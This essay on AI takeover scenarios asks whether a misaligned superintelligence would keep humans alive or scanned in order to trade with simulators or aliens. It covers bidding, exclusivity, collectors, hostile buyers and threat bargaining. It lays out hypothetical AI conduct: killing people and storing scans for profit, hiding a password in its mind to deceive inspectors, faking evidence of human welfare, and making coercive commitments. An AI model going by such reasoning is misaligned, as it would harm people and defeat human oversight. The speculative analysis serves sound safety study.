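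Human bidders could still lose to richer ones. Matolcsi suggested simulating Earth inside a much smaller universe than ours, so that a simulated AI would suspect that the world outside was vastly larger and that even a tiny part of it was worth having. An AI in our universe might likewise suspect that a larger universe lay outside ours, but it would have no reason to assume that the owners of that universe were human. Greenblatt doubted that the method would work as described, because he expected bidders to have to offer more to AIs in universes that carry greater weight.

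In an infinite universe there is no simple way to count simulations, so the AI must weight them by some other rule. One candidate is the Solomonoff prior, which considers every program that could have produced the AI's observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, described how agents inside some of these programs could alter their simulations to influence our predictions. Under this prior, a single simulation can outweigh many others if its universe, and its place in that universe, are simple to describe. The most influential bidders would then be those in simple universes, who might not be the richest. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, came to give the malign prior argument some credence but still had many reservations about whether it works.

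Simulators with different goals might also compromise. Matolcsi suggested that all of them would want humans to give power to an AI that works out how common each set of values is among simulators and then serves them all. A commenter on his earlier post had proposed something similar, in which the AI rewrites itself to pursue whatever goal satisfies the largest number of others. Such a compromise might suit friendly bidders, because if few other simulators cared what happened on Earth, the AI could let humans keep the planet and give the others what they wanted elsewhere.

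## Aliens who buy stored human minds

Soares's 2022 essay describes how causal trade might rescue humans. The paperclipper scans human brains before killing everyone. It keeps the scans, which take few resources to store, in case aliens at the edge of its territory would trade paperclips for them. If the aliens are friendly, they buy the scans and let the scanned people live in a small pocket of alien space.

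In the comments to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt argued that the main drawback of scanning everyone, for the AI, is the short delay while it rounds people up. Moving them into shelters would cause a similar delay, so he did not think scanning would save the AI much compared with sheltering them. But an AI that just wants something to sell could scan only a few thousand people.

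Soares described the sale as humans destroying all the value in their part of the universe, getting themselves killed, and then relying on the competence and compassion of aliens. He still thought anyone who wanted to discuss distant rescuers should discuss this version, because it has fewer steps than acausal trade. Aliens at the border only have to want the scans and hand over the paperclips. He thought the extra bargaining step in acausal trade gave people far more chances to get confused and make optimistic mistakes.

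Without that step, it is easier to see that the aliens may well not be nice. Soares thought the same problem affected acausal trade, where the complications make it harder to see. An AI selling minds at the border has no reason of its own to refuse cruel buyers, since it values their paperclips as much as anyone else's.

Kind customers can also give the AI a reason to kill people, if they will pay as much for a scan as for a living person. Suppose keeping a human population alive costs the AI 2, keeping scans costs it 0.1, and the aliens pay 3 for either. The AI makes a profit of 1 on living people and 2.9 on scans, so it kills the people and keeps the scans. To prevent this, the aliens would have to offer at least 1.9 more for a living population. If Greenblatt is right that the two costs are close, a much smaller premium would be enough.

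One commenter on Soares's essay argued that friendly aliens would have a reason to pay such a premium if they or the humans believe that a person survives only as long as their body does. On that view, a scan rescues nobody, so the aliens would want to buy physical survival.

### Is a scanned person dead?

Soares returned to the subject in a 2025 Twitter reply to Greenblatt. He took Greenblatt to be arguing that the AI might care about humans a little, or that it might sell backups of them to aliens. Greenblatt seemed to him to put the second possibility above 50%, which Soares doubted because the outcome looked rather specific. Greenblatt's 75% estimate for trade covers more than the sale of backups, since it includes acausal deals and refers to keeping humans alive.

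Soares also expected most versions of the sale to include a step that most people would call death. He asked what we should say if several buyers each get a copy of you, if you only start running in an alien zoo billions of years later, or if the aliens distort your mind before restoring you. He considered all this a tangent. He was happy to acknowledge that some people think such sales likely, but he didn't think they were worth a caveat when explaining the basic danger of AI.

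In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt does not count uploading (scanning a mind and running it on a computer) as death if the person consents to it or would be fine with it on reflection. He does count it as death if the person would object on reflection, for example because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. He also counts it as death to turn someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent. Life in an alien zoo could therefore count as survival for people who would accept it, but a badly distorted mind would not.

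The long wait for a buyer is harder to classify. Greenblatt agreed with a commenter that a scan nobody ever runs is a dead person. He thought this would rarely happen, because running some uploads takes so few resources that an AI with any motive to do it would. But an AI that keeps scans only to sell them has no such motive until it finds a buyer. Greenblatt defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years of the takeover. If all the scans stayed in storage for those 300 years, whether humanity had gone extinct would depend on a sale that might be tens of millions of years away.

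Another commenter questioned how much consent on reflection should count. Suppose an AI lets people choose between dying, living in a shelter, and living as uploads with a thousand times the standard of living. The commenter expected most people to choose uploading after some thought, but called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best" because most people, with their present beliefs, would consider uploading closer to death than to survival. Greenblatt agreed that such cases were messy but said they made little difference to his numbers. He expected much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from a wish to give them what they want, and thought that keeping their bodies alive would not take much more effort.

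Someone else remarked that many religious people would rather die than be uploaded and traded to an alien zoo. Greenblatt's rule would count their uploading as death unless they changed their minds on reflection.

Greenblatt and Soares are closer on the sale of scans than their overall estimates suggest. Whether an uploaded person counts as dead under Greenblatt's definition depends on what happens to them after the upload, and an AI that sells to any customer leaves that to the customer. Unless most customers are kind, many of the people it sells would be dead by his definition as well as by Soares's.

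### One scan, many buyers

Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something about as bad to humans as killing them. If the AI could sell the humans only once, a cruel buyer who bid less would get nothing. But the AI can sell copies of scanned minds to many buyers, so a cruel buyer only has to cover the trivial cost of another copy.

Suppose that friendly aliens pay 3 for a copy of the human scans, and two other buyers pay 1 each. The AI sells to all three and collects 5. If the friendly aliens want to be the only owners, they also have to make up the 2 that the AI would lose by turning the others away, so they pay at least 5 instead of 3.

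If the same three were bidding for a planet the AI had little use for, the friendly aliens would win with any bid above 1, and a hundred rivals offering 1 each would not change that. For scans, a hundred such rivals would add 100 to the price of exclusivity, because the friendly aliens have to match the sum of their offers. Buyers too poor to win an auction for Earth could still make it impossible to keep others from getting human minds.

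One commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that scans might attract higher bids because curious zookeepers would push up the price for altruists. That would happen if the altruists wanted to be the only buyers. Otherwise the AI could sell copies to everyone, so more customers would increase its income without raising the price of each copy.

The friendly aliens could try to save money by refusing to buy unless they were the only customers. The AI would then choose their 3 over the 2 from the other buyers. But the AI might not believe the refusal. Even if it sold two copies to the others first, the people in the remaining scans would still need rescuing, and aliens who would have paid 3 to give them a good life presumably still would. The AI could therefore collect both payments.

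The friendly aliens might not need to exclude every other buyer. If one rival wants the scans for a museum and another wants to torture the people in them, the friendly aliens could pay the AI just 1 to turn the torturer away. This only works if the museum never sells copies. The AI would also want to prevent such sales, because the museum could undercut its prices and take its customers.

The AI would also charge for the sales it might lose to civilizations it had not met yet. If it expected to meet ten more, each with a 20% chance of paying 1 for a copy, it would want another 2 for agreeing not to sell to any of them. The friendly aliens would then have to pay at least 7 for scans that would have cost them 3 without exclusivity.

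### Could the buyers verify exclusivity?

Exclusivity is worth paying for only if the AI keeps its promise to delete its other copies of the file. Buyers would find this much harder to check than whether a planet is still there.

Distance makes this harder. If the nearest expanding civilizations are 100 million light years away, as Matolcsi estimated, and the AI met them about halfway, its territory would be 100 million light years across. News of a sale on one side would take at least 100 million years to reach the other. The friendly aliens could pay in instalments and stop if another copy turned up, but if the other buyer kept its purchase secret, the AI would keep collecting them.

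They could also try to inspect the AI. The essay *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares on how AIs might come to trust each other. One AI might inspect another's mind, or redesign its own so that others could see it was trustworthy. Two AIs might build a third that both trusted to represent their joint interests. If any of these methods worked, the paperclipper would have a good reason to use it, because it could get more in exchange for a promise that buyers believed.

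According to the essay, mutual inspection would probably not be safe between strangers. An AI that opens its mind to another reveals its goals, its abilities and any weaknesses the other could exploit. If the other AI is more advanced, it may also be able to look trustworthy while hiding its real goals.

Soares gave an example of such deception in 2022, in which a paperclipper hides a password in an obscure part of its mind and cooperates only with those who understand it well enough to find the password. He expected an alien superintelligence to find the password but humans to miss it. The AI could therefore still cheat neighbours who understood it less well than they thought.

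Even an honest mind at the border might not know about every copy, because another part of the AI, tens of millions of light years away, could have kept one. A jointly built AI could supervise future sales, but it would arrive long after the original scans were made and might be unable to find every copy.

The buyers would also have to check that the scans were genuine. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* raises a similar problem for living humans. If distant observers cannot easily verify how well humans are doing, an AI may find it easier to kill them and fake the evidence. The essay has no strong answer and treats this as one of the weaker parts of its argument. An AI selling scans could invent plausible people, and aliens who had never met a human might not notice. Buying living humans would solve part of this problem but not guarantee exclusivity, because the AI could have scanned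 them before handing them over.

### Turchin's case for preserving humans

Alexey Turchin, who comments on the forums as avturchin, expects an AI to preserve humans for trade with possible aliens, the owners of a simulation, or future versions of itself. He calls this plan D, the fallback if alignment, a pause in development, and boxing or destroying the AI all fail.

In a comment, he roughly estimated that a young AI, one not yet superintelligent, should assign at least a 10% chance to being in a simulation and about a 10% chance to meeting aliens. In each case, he put the chance that preserving humans would make some difference at 10%. That gives 1% for each case, so he concluded that preserving humans would remove a 2% risk to the AI's survival.

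He estimated that preserving humans would take very few of the AI's resources. A space station with an apartment for every person would need about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, or a billionth of the Earth. In *Message to Any Future AI*, he put the expected utility of human atoms to the AI at less than one part in ten billion. Even a 1% risk of losing everything it would ever own would matter far more to the AI than these resources. Even if his probabilities were a thousand times too high, the AI would still have a reason to preserve humans.

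A more serious objection is that the small chance of humans rebelling against the AI might cancel out any small chance that preserving them helps it. Turchin replies in *Message to Any Future AI* that an AI that spares humans can still kill them later, while one that exterminates them cannot undo that choice. He also thinks the AI could make the risk of keeping them as low as it liked. This is a reasonable answer for an AI that expects customers, since it can wait to find out what they want.

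But the AI could keep many of the same options open by killing people and storing their brains. Turchin thought that scanning would take too many resources for a very young AI, which might therefore keep people alive until a later stage, when it had less use for their atoms. Someone replied that cryonics, which preserves bodies by freezing, and plastination, which preserves tissue with plastic, should take far fewer resources than housing people in space. An AI could then kill people early and scan their brains when it was ready. *Message to Any Future AI* has a section headed "Kill us in reversible way".

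Turchin's argument also requires that the aliens who care how the AI treats humans prefer, on balance, that it keep them. Otherwise, preserving humans would not reduce the risk to the AI. The aliens need not be kind, because those who want to harm human minds give the AI the same reason to preserve them as those who want to rescue them. More customers of either kind make preservation more likely, but it is good for the people preserved only if the customers treat them well. One reader of Greenblatt's post thought the aliens would have to be kind in a very specific way, regretting the loss of humans even if a trillion happy beings existed elsewhere.

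A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a post that gives a future AI reasons to preserve humanity, had a similar worry. Some of those reasons rely on small chances of large benefits to the AI. The commenter feared that using these reasons would reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of suffering, because they might not encourage the AI to maintain lives worth living. The commenter was not confident that they would affect either risk much.

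One way to address this is to send the message proposed in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*. It would ask aliens to treat an AI more favourably if it has treated its creators well, and promise that humans will do the same for any AI the aliens create. Turchin also favours sending messages to aliens to ask for help. Under the proposed rule, an AI that killed everyone and then offered their scans for sale should not expect a reward. But the message could only influence aliens willing to follow the rule, and it might tell others that human minds could one day be for sale.

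## Collectors who want humans kept in a particular state

A buyer can value humans highly without wanting them to keep living as they choose. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a critic of Greenblatt's estimates described several such buyers. Some might offer more for a humanity that the AI had left fully intact, with its own star system. Others might care about humanity but prefer an untouched copy, because they would see people who had lived on for millions of years in poor conditions as a stunted version of the original. Many others might find humans interesting without caring about them, and want a copy to study.

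The critic compared this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile. A standard reply is that there could be many gods who want different things. An AI that keeps humans in case somebody offers something in return has the same problem, because the possible trading partners want humans in different states. The critic later called the curious partners "Weird Curious Zookeepers" and the ones who want people left to live as they are "Very Specific Altruists".

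The critic thought trade was at most 50% likely to save people from something like death, and would have said less than 1% if not for doubts about the reasoning. Greenblatt was much more hopeful.

### When does an archive conflict with living people?

Most of these collectors need not compete with each other or with friendly bidders. Scans can be copied, so the AI could sell one to an archive and another to a zoo while the people stayed alive. If friendly bidders offer 3 for a living population and an archive offers 2 for a copy, the AI can accept both offers and collect 5.

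The conflict begins when a collector objects to the living population. Someone who thinks that millions of years in poor conditions would spoil humanity might make the AI an offer to keep anyone from living through them. If this collector offers 4 for an archive with no living humans alongside it, the AI prefers that to the friendly bidders' 3. The collector may sincerely care about humanity and may plan to wake the people in the archive when it can give them better conditions.

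Friendly bidders could respond by asking for better conditions for humans. Greenblatt estimated that giving humans a star, a few decades after the takeover, would take far less than one part in 10²⁰ of all galactic resources. A collector who objected only to the poor conditions would then have no reason to bid for an empty Earth. But a collector who wanted people exactly as they were on the day of the takeover would still object, since people with their own star would change too.

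Some zookeepers might not need real humans. Another commenter suggested that a low-resource imitation could satisfy a preference for living humans, much as a plush toy can satisfy the wish for a pet. The commenter was talking about an AI's own preferences, but a buyer who only wanted something human-like to look at could also accept an imitation, unlike one who wants these particular people to survive. A buyer who accepted an imitation would have no need to buy scans of humans, but this would not help the people scanned.

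### Scanning first and finding buyers later

The critic's main argument was that the AI would have to decide before it had built its "Jupiter brains", computers the size of planets. It would still be unsure who was out there, how much they would offer, whether aliens or acausal trade were real, and which buyers it could reach most easily.

The critic argued that scanning everyone would keep the most options open. The AI could sell the scans as they were, or use them later to rebuild the solar system and everyone in it. It would lose only the buyers who insisted that the original solar system continue without interruption, and that seemed to the critic a very strange thing to care about so strongly. An AI that kept only a living population would be left with the altruists as buyers and lose the zookeepers, whose bids might have raised the price.

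Suppose the AI expects the following buyers, and that each would buy without asking for exclusivity.

| Buyer | Chance of appearing | Payment | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists who insist on unbroken life | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Altruists who accept rebuilt people | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Collectors who want an untouched archive | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| Curious zookeepers who want scans | 50% | 2 | 1 |

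An AI that scans everyone and also keeps them alive can expect 5, compared with 4 if it scans them and lets them die, and 3 if it keeps them alive without scanning them. The critic is right that scanning alone is better than keeping people alive alone. But an AI that scans people will also keep them alive if doing so uses less than the extra 1 it expects from the altruists who insist on unbroken life.

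This assumes that the AI can scan a brain without destroying it. If it can't, it could scan a few thousand people and leave the rest alone, which would satisfy most zookeepers but perhaps not a collector who wanted everyone. It could also put off scanning until a customer appeared. By then the people would have changed, so the archive collectors might no longer want them, but the zookeepers probably would.

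The argument for scanning is also weaker if the AI can learn about its buyers before it has to decide. Greenblatt thought it plausible that AIs would have enough intelligence and computing power to trade acausally before their industrial growth killed people. His example was the race ending of *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which competition between AI developers ends with AIs killing humanity. He thought the AIs there could probably have traded acausally reasonably well before they killed anyone. He admitted this is messier if the best way to take over involves killing people.

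An AI hoping to sell to aliens at its border has no such way to find out early what they want. If the nearest aliens are tens of millions of years away, it must decide what to store long before it can ask them. The critic's argument therefore applies better to causal trade than to acausal trade.

### How much more does a living population cost?

Whether the AI keeps people alive as well as scanning them depends on how many more resources that takes. Earlier in September 2025, in the comments on Raemon's post *The title is reasonable* (2025), Greenblatt told Soares that once AIs had fully secured their power, keeping people physically alive would take between one and a thousand times the resources needed to upload them. He considered the difference small because both amounts are tiny compared with what the AI would own. He also expected some humans to be physically alive in most worlds where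 AIs take over.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* quoted this and thought even a factor of a thousand seemed far too low for comparing many generations of living people with scans that the AI stored and never ran. Greenblatt replied that the long-term upkeep hardly matters, because most of the AI's loss comes from the initial delay. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then finish expanding. He put this delay at probably less than a month. The commenter came to agree that the main question was how long the AI would be delayed and how much it valued what it lost.

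Leaving Earth intact would take longer. Greenblatt put the delay at less than three years and probably less than one. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, a one-month delay loses a quarter of a galaxy and a three-year delay loses nine. Another commenter remarked that a rescue would take far more resources for an AI that cared about whales or chimpanzees as much as humans, partly because it would have to untangle the ecosystems those animals live in.

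The critic's argument that few altruists would insist on unbroken life concerns buyers who want an unmodified solar system to continue. There may be few of those, but buyers who only want nobody to be killed are asking for much less. They could accept shelters on a wrecked Earth, and if scanning everyone would delay the AI by about a month anyway, sheltering people as well might add little. An AI could therefore have a good reason to keep people alive even if it had no reason to preserve the Earth.

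### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt described his post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. His main guesses were that about half of people would die and that extinction was about 25% likely. These guesses combine several estimates.

He began with an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because they cared about humans or because someone offered them something in return. He gave about a 20% chance that such a motivation would not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose them more than a millionth of what they valued, or they might be in an industrial race where none could slow down without falling behind. An AI might also never get around to such a minor priority. Together these figures give about a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough.

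After allowing for stronger motivations and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he put extinction from industrial growth at 15%. He added 5% for extinction from the takeover itself, if industrial growth did not cause it, and 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them, for a total of roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expected about 35% of people to die, so the overall expected share of deaths is about half.

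Offers to trade for humans mostly affect deaths from industrial growth. Greenblatt thought a very small motivation to spare people would do little to prevent killings during the takeover, when killing people might help the AI win. A collector's offer could therefore save very few people from being killed in the takeover unless it was large.

Under Greenblatt's definitions of death and extinction, humanity would be extinct if a collector bought everyone for an archive and never ran them, but might not be if a zookeeper ran them. He leaves aside humans the AI might later create who do not descend in some way from people alive now. He also doesn't count it as extinction if people knowingly choose to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman.

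Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic later in the thread. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity, or do something similarly bad to them, to about 35%. The post had given a 25% chance that it would kill a high fraction of people. He also put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. This was up from 15% if he meant extinction from industrial growth, but unchanged if he meant extinction from any cause. He attributed much of the revision to uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

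In the same comment he gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, apart from any trade, to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. His 75% for trade is for the same amount and assumes that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody offers more for another outcome. At Ord's rate, an AI would lose one ten-billionth of the reachable universe by delaying six months. That would be enough for shelters, but not for leaving Earth intact if doing so meant a year's delay.

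The second part of the condition excludes the case the critic was worried about. The chance that trade gives AIs enough reason to keep humans alive is 75% multiplied by the chance that both parts of the condition hold. If the condition has a two-thirds chance of holding, the result is 50%. A chance of about 13% gives 10%, and a chance slightly above 1% gives the critic's 1%. The critic could therefore accept the 75% and still expect trade to fail, because of rivals or because AIs ignore distant offers.

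The condition also has a large effect on the combined estimate. If the AI's own concern and the incentive from trade were independent, and the condition were certain to hold, the chance of at least one of them would be 84%. This is close to the 85% in the post, which suggests that Greenblatt gave little weight to rival bids. If the condition had only a 50% chance of holding, the combined figure would be 59%.

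The two reasons are probably not independent. The critic pointed out that Greenblatt's hopes for AIs that care and for buyers who respect human agency may both depend on minds naturally developing kindness. Greenblatt agreed that they were correlated. He would lower both estimates if he thought that humans, on reflection, would not care about rescuing other humans who wanted to stay physically alive. The chance that at least one reason holds is therefore lower than calculated.

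### Do buyers who value humans respect their choices?

Greenblatt doubted that the highest bidder would want something as bad for humans as death, and expected much of the effort to save humans to come from respect for their preferences. He also asked about people who might trade with the AI to stop it from doing anything to humans that the humans considered as bad as death, at least until the humans had thought about it further. These people would oppose forced scanning even if they didn't want anything as specific as an undisturbed solar system.

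The critic thought that plenty of high bidders would want to help humans without giving them exactly what they asked for. They might offer "a pretty nice zoo" that also served some other purpose. An AI might decide that it knew better than people did what they would want after a month's thought, and upload them without waiting. The critic thought aliens' wishes were very unlikely to match those of people now alive, because aliens could care about so many things. The critic allowed that respect for boundaries might be unusually common, because many kinds of minds could settle on it. But there are many ways to apply it, and an alien's version might not include leaving humans in their own bodies.

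The critic suggested that a Jupiter brain might relate to human agency as humans relate to the agency of trees, rather than that of dogs. A person can wish a tree well and still have to decide almost everything for it. The critic thought such a mind might well be wiser and kinder toward humans than humans are toward trees. But unlike trees, humans can say that they don't want to be scanned, so a buyer who wants to know their wishes doesn't have to guess.

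Elsewhere in the thread, Greenblatt asked whether humans who met less powerful aliens on a planet would do something as bad as killing them just to turn the planet into computers. He thought it reasonably plausible that a powerful mind would respect the preferences of existing intelligent agents.

One commenter replied by imagining a planet of conscious paperclippers whose conventional morality told them to build a superintelligence that would turn everyone, including their children, into paperclips. With a different upbringing, the children could have lives of their own. The commenter predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. The example shows how someone can care about people and still override their choices, but the humans would be intervening to keep the children alive. Buyers with the same attitude would side with people on Earth who want to live.

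Another commenter came closer to describing a collector, suggesting that humans might care what aliens wanted and still upload them against their will, because the same matter could then support vastly more aliens or humans. In the comments on the earlier post, Raemon noted that colonizers had wiped out large parts of some populations and moved the survivors to reservations, and expected AIs to be much less kind than Europeans had been. Raemon was discussing what an AI itself might do, but distant buyers could be just as willing to keep people alive on terms those people had not chosen.

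Greenblatt's position does not require most buyers to respect human choices. He wrote that a tiny fraction of entities could be enough if they spent a substantial share of their resources. His figures for evolved life, discussed earlier, imply a fund about fifty times what is needed to compensate every AI for a year's delay. If buyers who insisted on keeping people alive supplied just 2% of that fund, their share would cover the year, and less than 0.2% would cover a month. The other buyers could spend all their money on archives and zoos without changing this, as long as they did not pay the AI to get rid of living people.

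Buyers who wanted people alive would have to outbid any collectors who did pay for that. If the collectors provided 10% of the fund, these buyers would need to provide about 12% to cover a year's delay. Most of the things on the critic's long list of what aliens might want are compatible with a living population, so the list is less of a threat than it first appears. The greater danger is a well-funded minority who value humans only in a state that prevents them from living human lives.

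Greenblatt's case also depends on the size of the fund. If the fund were the billionth that Soares thought possible, it would cover only about 60% of a one-month delay, even if every buyer respected human choices.

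## Buyers who want humans harmed, and sellers who threaten it

A collector can make people's lives worse without wishing them ill, but some buyers might want the harm itself. A commenter on Soares's 2022 essay pointed out that kind aliens might have to compete with others elsewhere for a say in what becomes of humans. If those others have a frightening morality, nobody can say what they would want done with human bodies and minds. Aliens at the AI's border could buy scans and do the harm themselves, while a civilization in another universe would have to trade with the AI to get it done.

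Two kinds of party might make such an offer. A sincere hostile bidder values harm to humans, or wants to use them in a way that harms them, and would give up resources for this even if nobody else cared. A threatener gets nothing from the harm itself. It hopes that those who care about humans will give it something to prevent the harm, and it would leave humans alone if it expected to get nothing. Both can make the same demand, but friendly bidders need to respond to them differently.

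### Who would pay to harm humans?

Greenblatt wrote in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that it was unclear why anyone would care about killing a powerless group of humans, or about doing something as bad to them, but he thought it was possible. The only mechanism he named was a threat, which the AI might make itself or might carry out in return for something from another system. He expected this to lead to outcomes worse than death. He gave no reason, but a plausible one is that a threatener wants to extract as much as it can, and people will usually give up more to save someone they care about from torture than from death.

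Greenblatt guessed that active motives to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them, contribute an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. Besides motives that arise from trade, these figures include the possibility that an AI develops its own preferences about humans because they are prominent in its training. He thought this fairly unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably prefer something less specific than a particular state of the humans now alive. He gave no separate figure for threats or hostile buyers, so they could account for almost none of the 8% or for most of it. The figures also count deaths, and he noted that people could suffer something as bad as death or worse without dying. The estimate may leave out victims whom a threatener would keep alive.

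A buyer could sincerely want humans harmed without being cruel. One commenter on the post favoured getting rid of a vulnerable paperclipper if humans found one at the far edge of the galaxy. Another wondered whether humans might judge that a culture should not continue to exist, and gave the Aztecs and Khmer Rouge Cambodia as test cases. Aliens could reach the same verdict about humans and trade with an AI to have it act on that verdict.

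Revenge is another possible motive. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, habryka thought that anyone who fooled a newly built superintelligence would probably face retaliation from older ones. Matolcsi denied that he meant to fool any AI. But if some of humanity's descendants did cheat young AIs, an older AI that could not reach the cheats might trade to have their relatives on Earth punished. If it did so only to deter others from cheating, it would be more like a threatener than a sincere bidder.

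A buyer might also harm people as a side effect, for example by putting a scanned mind through thousands of painful experiments to learn how humans think. This buyer has nothing against humans and would presumably accept a painless method that worked as well.

A civilization that wants suffering in general can produce it at home. Only a buyer that cares about these particular people, such as one that wants to punish them, has reason to trade for harm on Earth. Bidders who sincerely want humans harmed should therefore be rare. Unfortunately, they would not need to offer much, because harming stored minds takes far fewer resources than keeping a population alive and free.

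### How an offer to help can invite a threat

A threat is a commitment to do something that would leave both oneself and another worse off, made only to change the other's behaviour. One way to distinguish a threat from an ordinary offer is to ask what the AI would do if nobody were willing to pay. A paperclipper that would dismantle Earth anyway is not threatening anyone when it asks for compensation to spare it. It gains nothing by torturing people, so demanding money not to torture them is a threat.

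A threat of this kind works only if someone would give something up to prevent it. An AI offered ten planets for Earth learns that somebody cares about humans and can spare at least ten planets. Matolcsi hoped that AIs would find his post and treat it as evidence that someone would make such offers, but a threatener could use the same evidence. It might threaten to torture the humans unless it got twenty planets. Keeping the offer secret would not help much in acausal trade, since anyone who can predict the offer can probably predict the concern behind it.

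Let D be the payment a threatener demands, q the chance that it gets paid, and k the cost of carrying out the threat if it doesn't. The threat is worth making when

qD > (1 − q)k.

If a threatener demands ten planets, and torturing some stored minds would use a millionth of a planet, the threat is worth making even if the chance that the target gives in is only about one in ten million. If one friendly civilization in a thousand would give in, and the threatener cannot tell which, it expects to gain about ten thousand times what it risks. Refusing most threats therefore does little to discourage them.

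A threatener that perfectly predicted each civilization's answer would threaten only those that give in, and would never have to hurt anyone. Humans suffer when it wrongly expects a civilization to give in. Civilizations that refuse cannot fully protect them, because softer-hearted civilizations care about the same people and will give in, so threateners have a reason to keep trying.

### Charging people who fear a sale

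The AI might also gain from a hostile buyer without selling anything to it. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out how a seller can earn the most when each buyer cares which other buyer gets the goods.

Their main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. One estimate put the upkeep of a working arsenal at more than $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that Ukraine would sell weapons or nuclear material to someone else. Ukraine agreed to give up the arsenal, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million for dismantling weapons, and $200 million more from President Clinton. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

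In the model, a single seller has one indivisible good. Each buyer has a value for owning it and suffers some loss if another buyer gets it, and the size of the loss depends on who that buyer is. If the other buyers' total losses would exceed the new owner's gain no matter who got the good, the seller does best by keeping it and charging each buyer almost as much as the largest loss that buyer could suffer. The seller gets them to pay by committing in advance that if one buyer alone refuses to take part, the good will go to the rival whose ownership would harm that buyer most. Refusing is then slightly worse than paying.

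The paper is about weapons, patents and similar goods, not AI, but a misaligned AI holding humans would be in much the same position as the seller. Suppose a hostile buyer would give 2 planets for the humans, a friendly bidder would give up to 10 to prevent the sale, and the AI needs no resources to keep them. In an ordinary auction, the friendly bidder would win by offering slightly more than 2. An AI that can make binding commitments could instead demand almost 10 and commit to handing the humans to the hostile buyer if the friendly bidder refuses.

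If a second friendly bidder would pay up to 6, the AI could collect almost 16 in total, even though the hostile buyer never offered more than 2. Each friendly bidder might hope to save money by letting the other pay, but the AI can prevent this by promising to sell to the hostile buyer if either refuses.

This works only if the AI can commit to turning down 9 planets from a friendly bidder and taking 2 from a hostile one, which the model assumes it can. The model also assumes that buyers cannot "escape to the moon", meaning that a sale harms them even if they stay out of the bidding. That seems right for friendly bidders, who would still care about the humans after refusing to pay. Finally, the model assumes a single indivisible good, which fits living people better than scans, because the AI could keep copying scans unless someone bought exclusive rights.

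Jehiel and colleagues also considered buyers who know things the seller does not, including how much harm they would do to others. The seller can then account only for the expected harm, so it may sell to a buyer who does far more harm than average. For example, a torturer who would cause a friendly bidder a loss of 10 might look the same as nine harmless museums. The friendly bidder would pay at most 1 to stop a sale to an unknown member of this group. If that buyer offers 2, the AI sells, and one time in ten the humans go to the torturer.

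If every bidder in the model refused to deal with the AI, nobody would pay anything and all of them would be better off. But any one of them could then return and buy the good for slightly less than it was worth to them. In the example with planets, a boycott by the friendly bidders would let the hostile buyer have the humans for just under 2.

The friendly bidders could instead pay the hostile buyer a little over 2 to stay away, which would be cheaper than paying the AI almost 10. The paper describes it as hard to imagine the United States credibly paying possible buyers of nuclear material not to buy it. When buyers can pay each other, they can usually find an arrangement that suits them better than the seller's terms, but a seller who anticipates this can design new terms that tempt some of them to leave the arrangement. Paying hostile buyers to stay away would also encourage others to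 pretend to be hostile.

### Refusing to pay

Soares told Matolcsi that "sane reasoners" ignore threats. A threatener makes a threat only to get a response, so it has no reason to threaten a target that it knows will never give in. Some threateners might be foolish enough to carry out their threats anyway. In his 2022 essay, Soares argued that an AI should not give in to them either, because others would then make themselves equally foolish, and hide that they had done so, to take the AI's resources.

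Friendly bidders could apply the same policy to the AI that demands almost 10 planets. The hostile buyer really would give 2 planets, so the AI would gain 2 by selling to it if no one else made an offer. The AI can get the rest only by committing to turn down offers better than the hostile buyer's. A friendly bidder known to refuse threats could offer slightly more than 2, and the AI would do best to accept.

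It would be a mistake for the friendly bidder to offer nothing. Refusing to pay would remove a threatener's reason to hurt the humans, but a sincere hostile buyer wants them for its own purposes and would still pay 2. The friendly bidder therefore has to know whether the hostile buyer is real. A dishonest AI could invent one, and a friendly bidder in another universe would have to predict the AI's behaviour accurately to detect this.

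The friendly bidder and the AI may also disagree about which price between 2 and 10 is fair. One known response to unfair offers is to accept them just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. If the friendly bidder considers 6 fair and the AI insists on 8, the friendly bidder can agree with a probability slightly below two-thirds. Asking for 6 would bring the AI 4 more than the hostile buyer offers. Asking for 8 would bring it 6 more, but less than two-thirds of the time, so its expected gain would be below 4. An AI that understood this would ask for 6. But if it had its own idea of fairness and kept asking for 8, the humans would go to the hostile buyer more than a third of the time, and they would bear most of the harm from a bargaining policy they did not choose.

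The two sides may disagree about which offers are threats. Matolcsi denied that his offer was a threat. Soares replied that it would be one for an AI that cares about its experiences weighted across its copies, and that such an AI would ignore the offer.

A small example shows how both could be right. Suppose an AI is certain to survive in the real world, and humans create nine simulated copies of it, each with a 25% chance of survival if it refuses to cooperate. If the AI cares about how many copies survive in total, the offer helps it even if it refuses, because it expects 3.25 survivors instead of 1. If it cares about the average copy's chance of survival, the offer is a threat, because that chance drops from 100% to 32.5% if it refuses.

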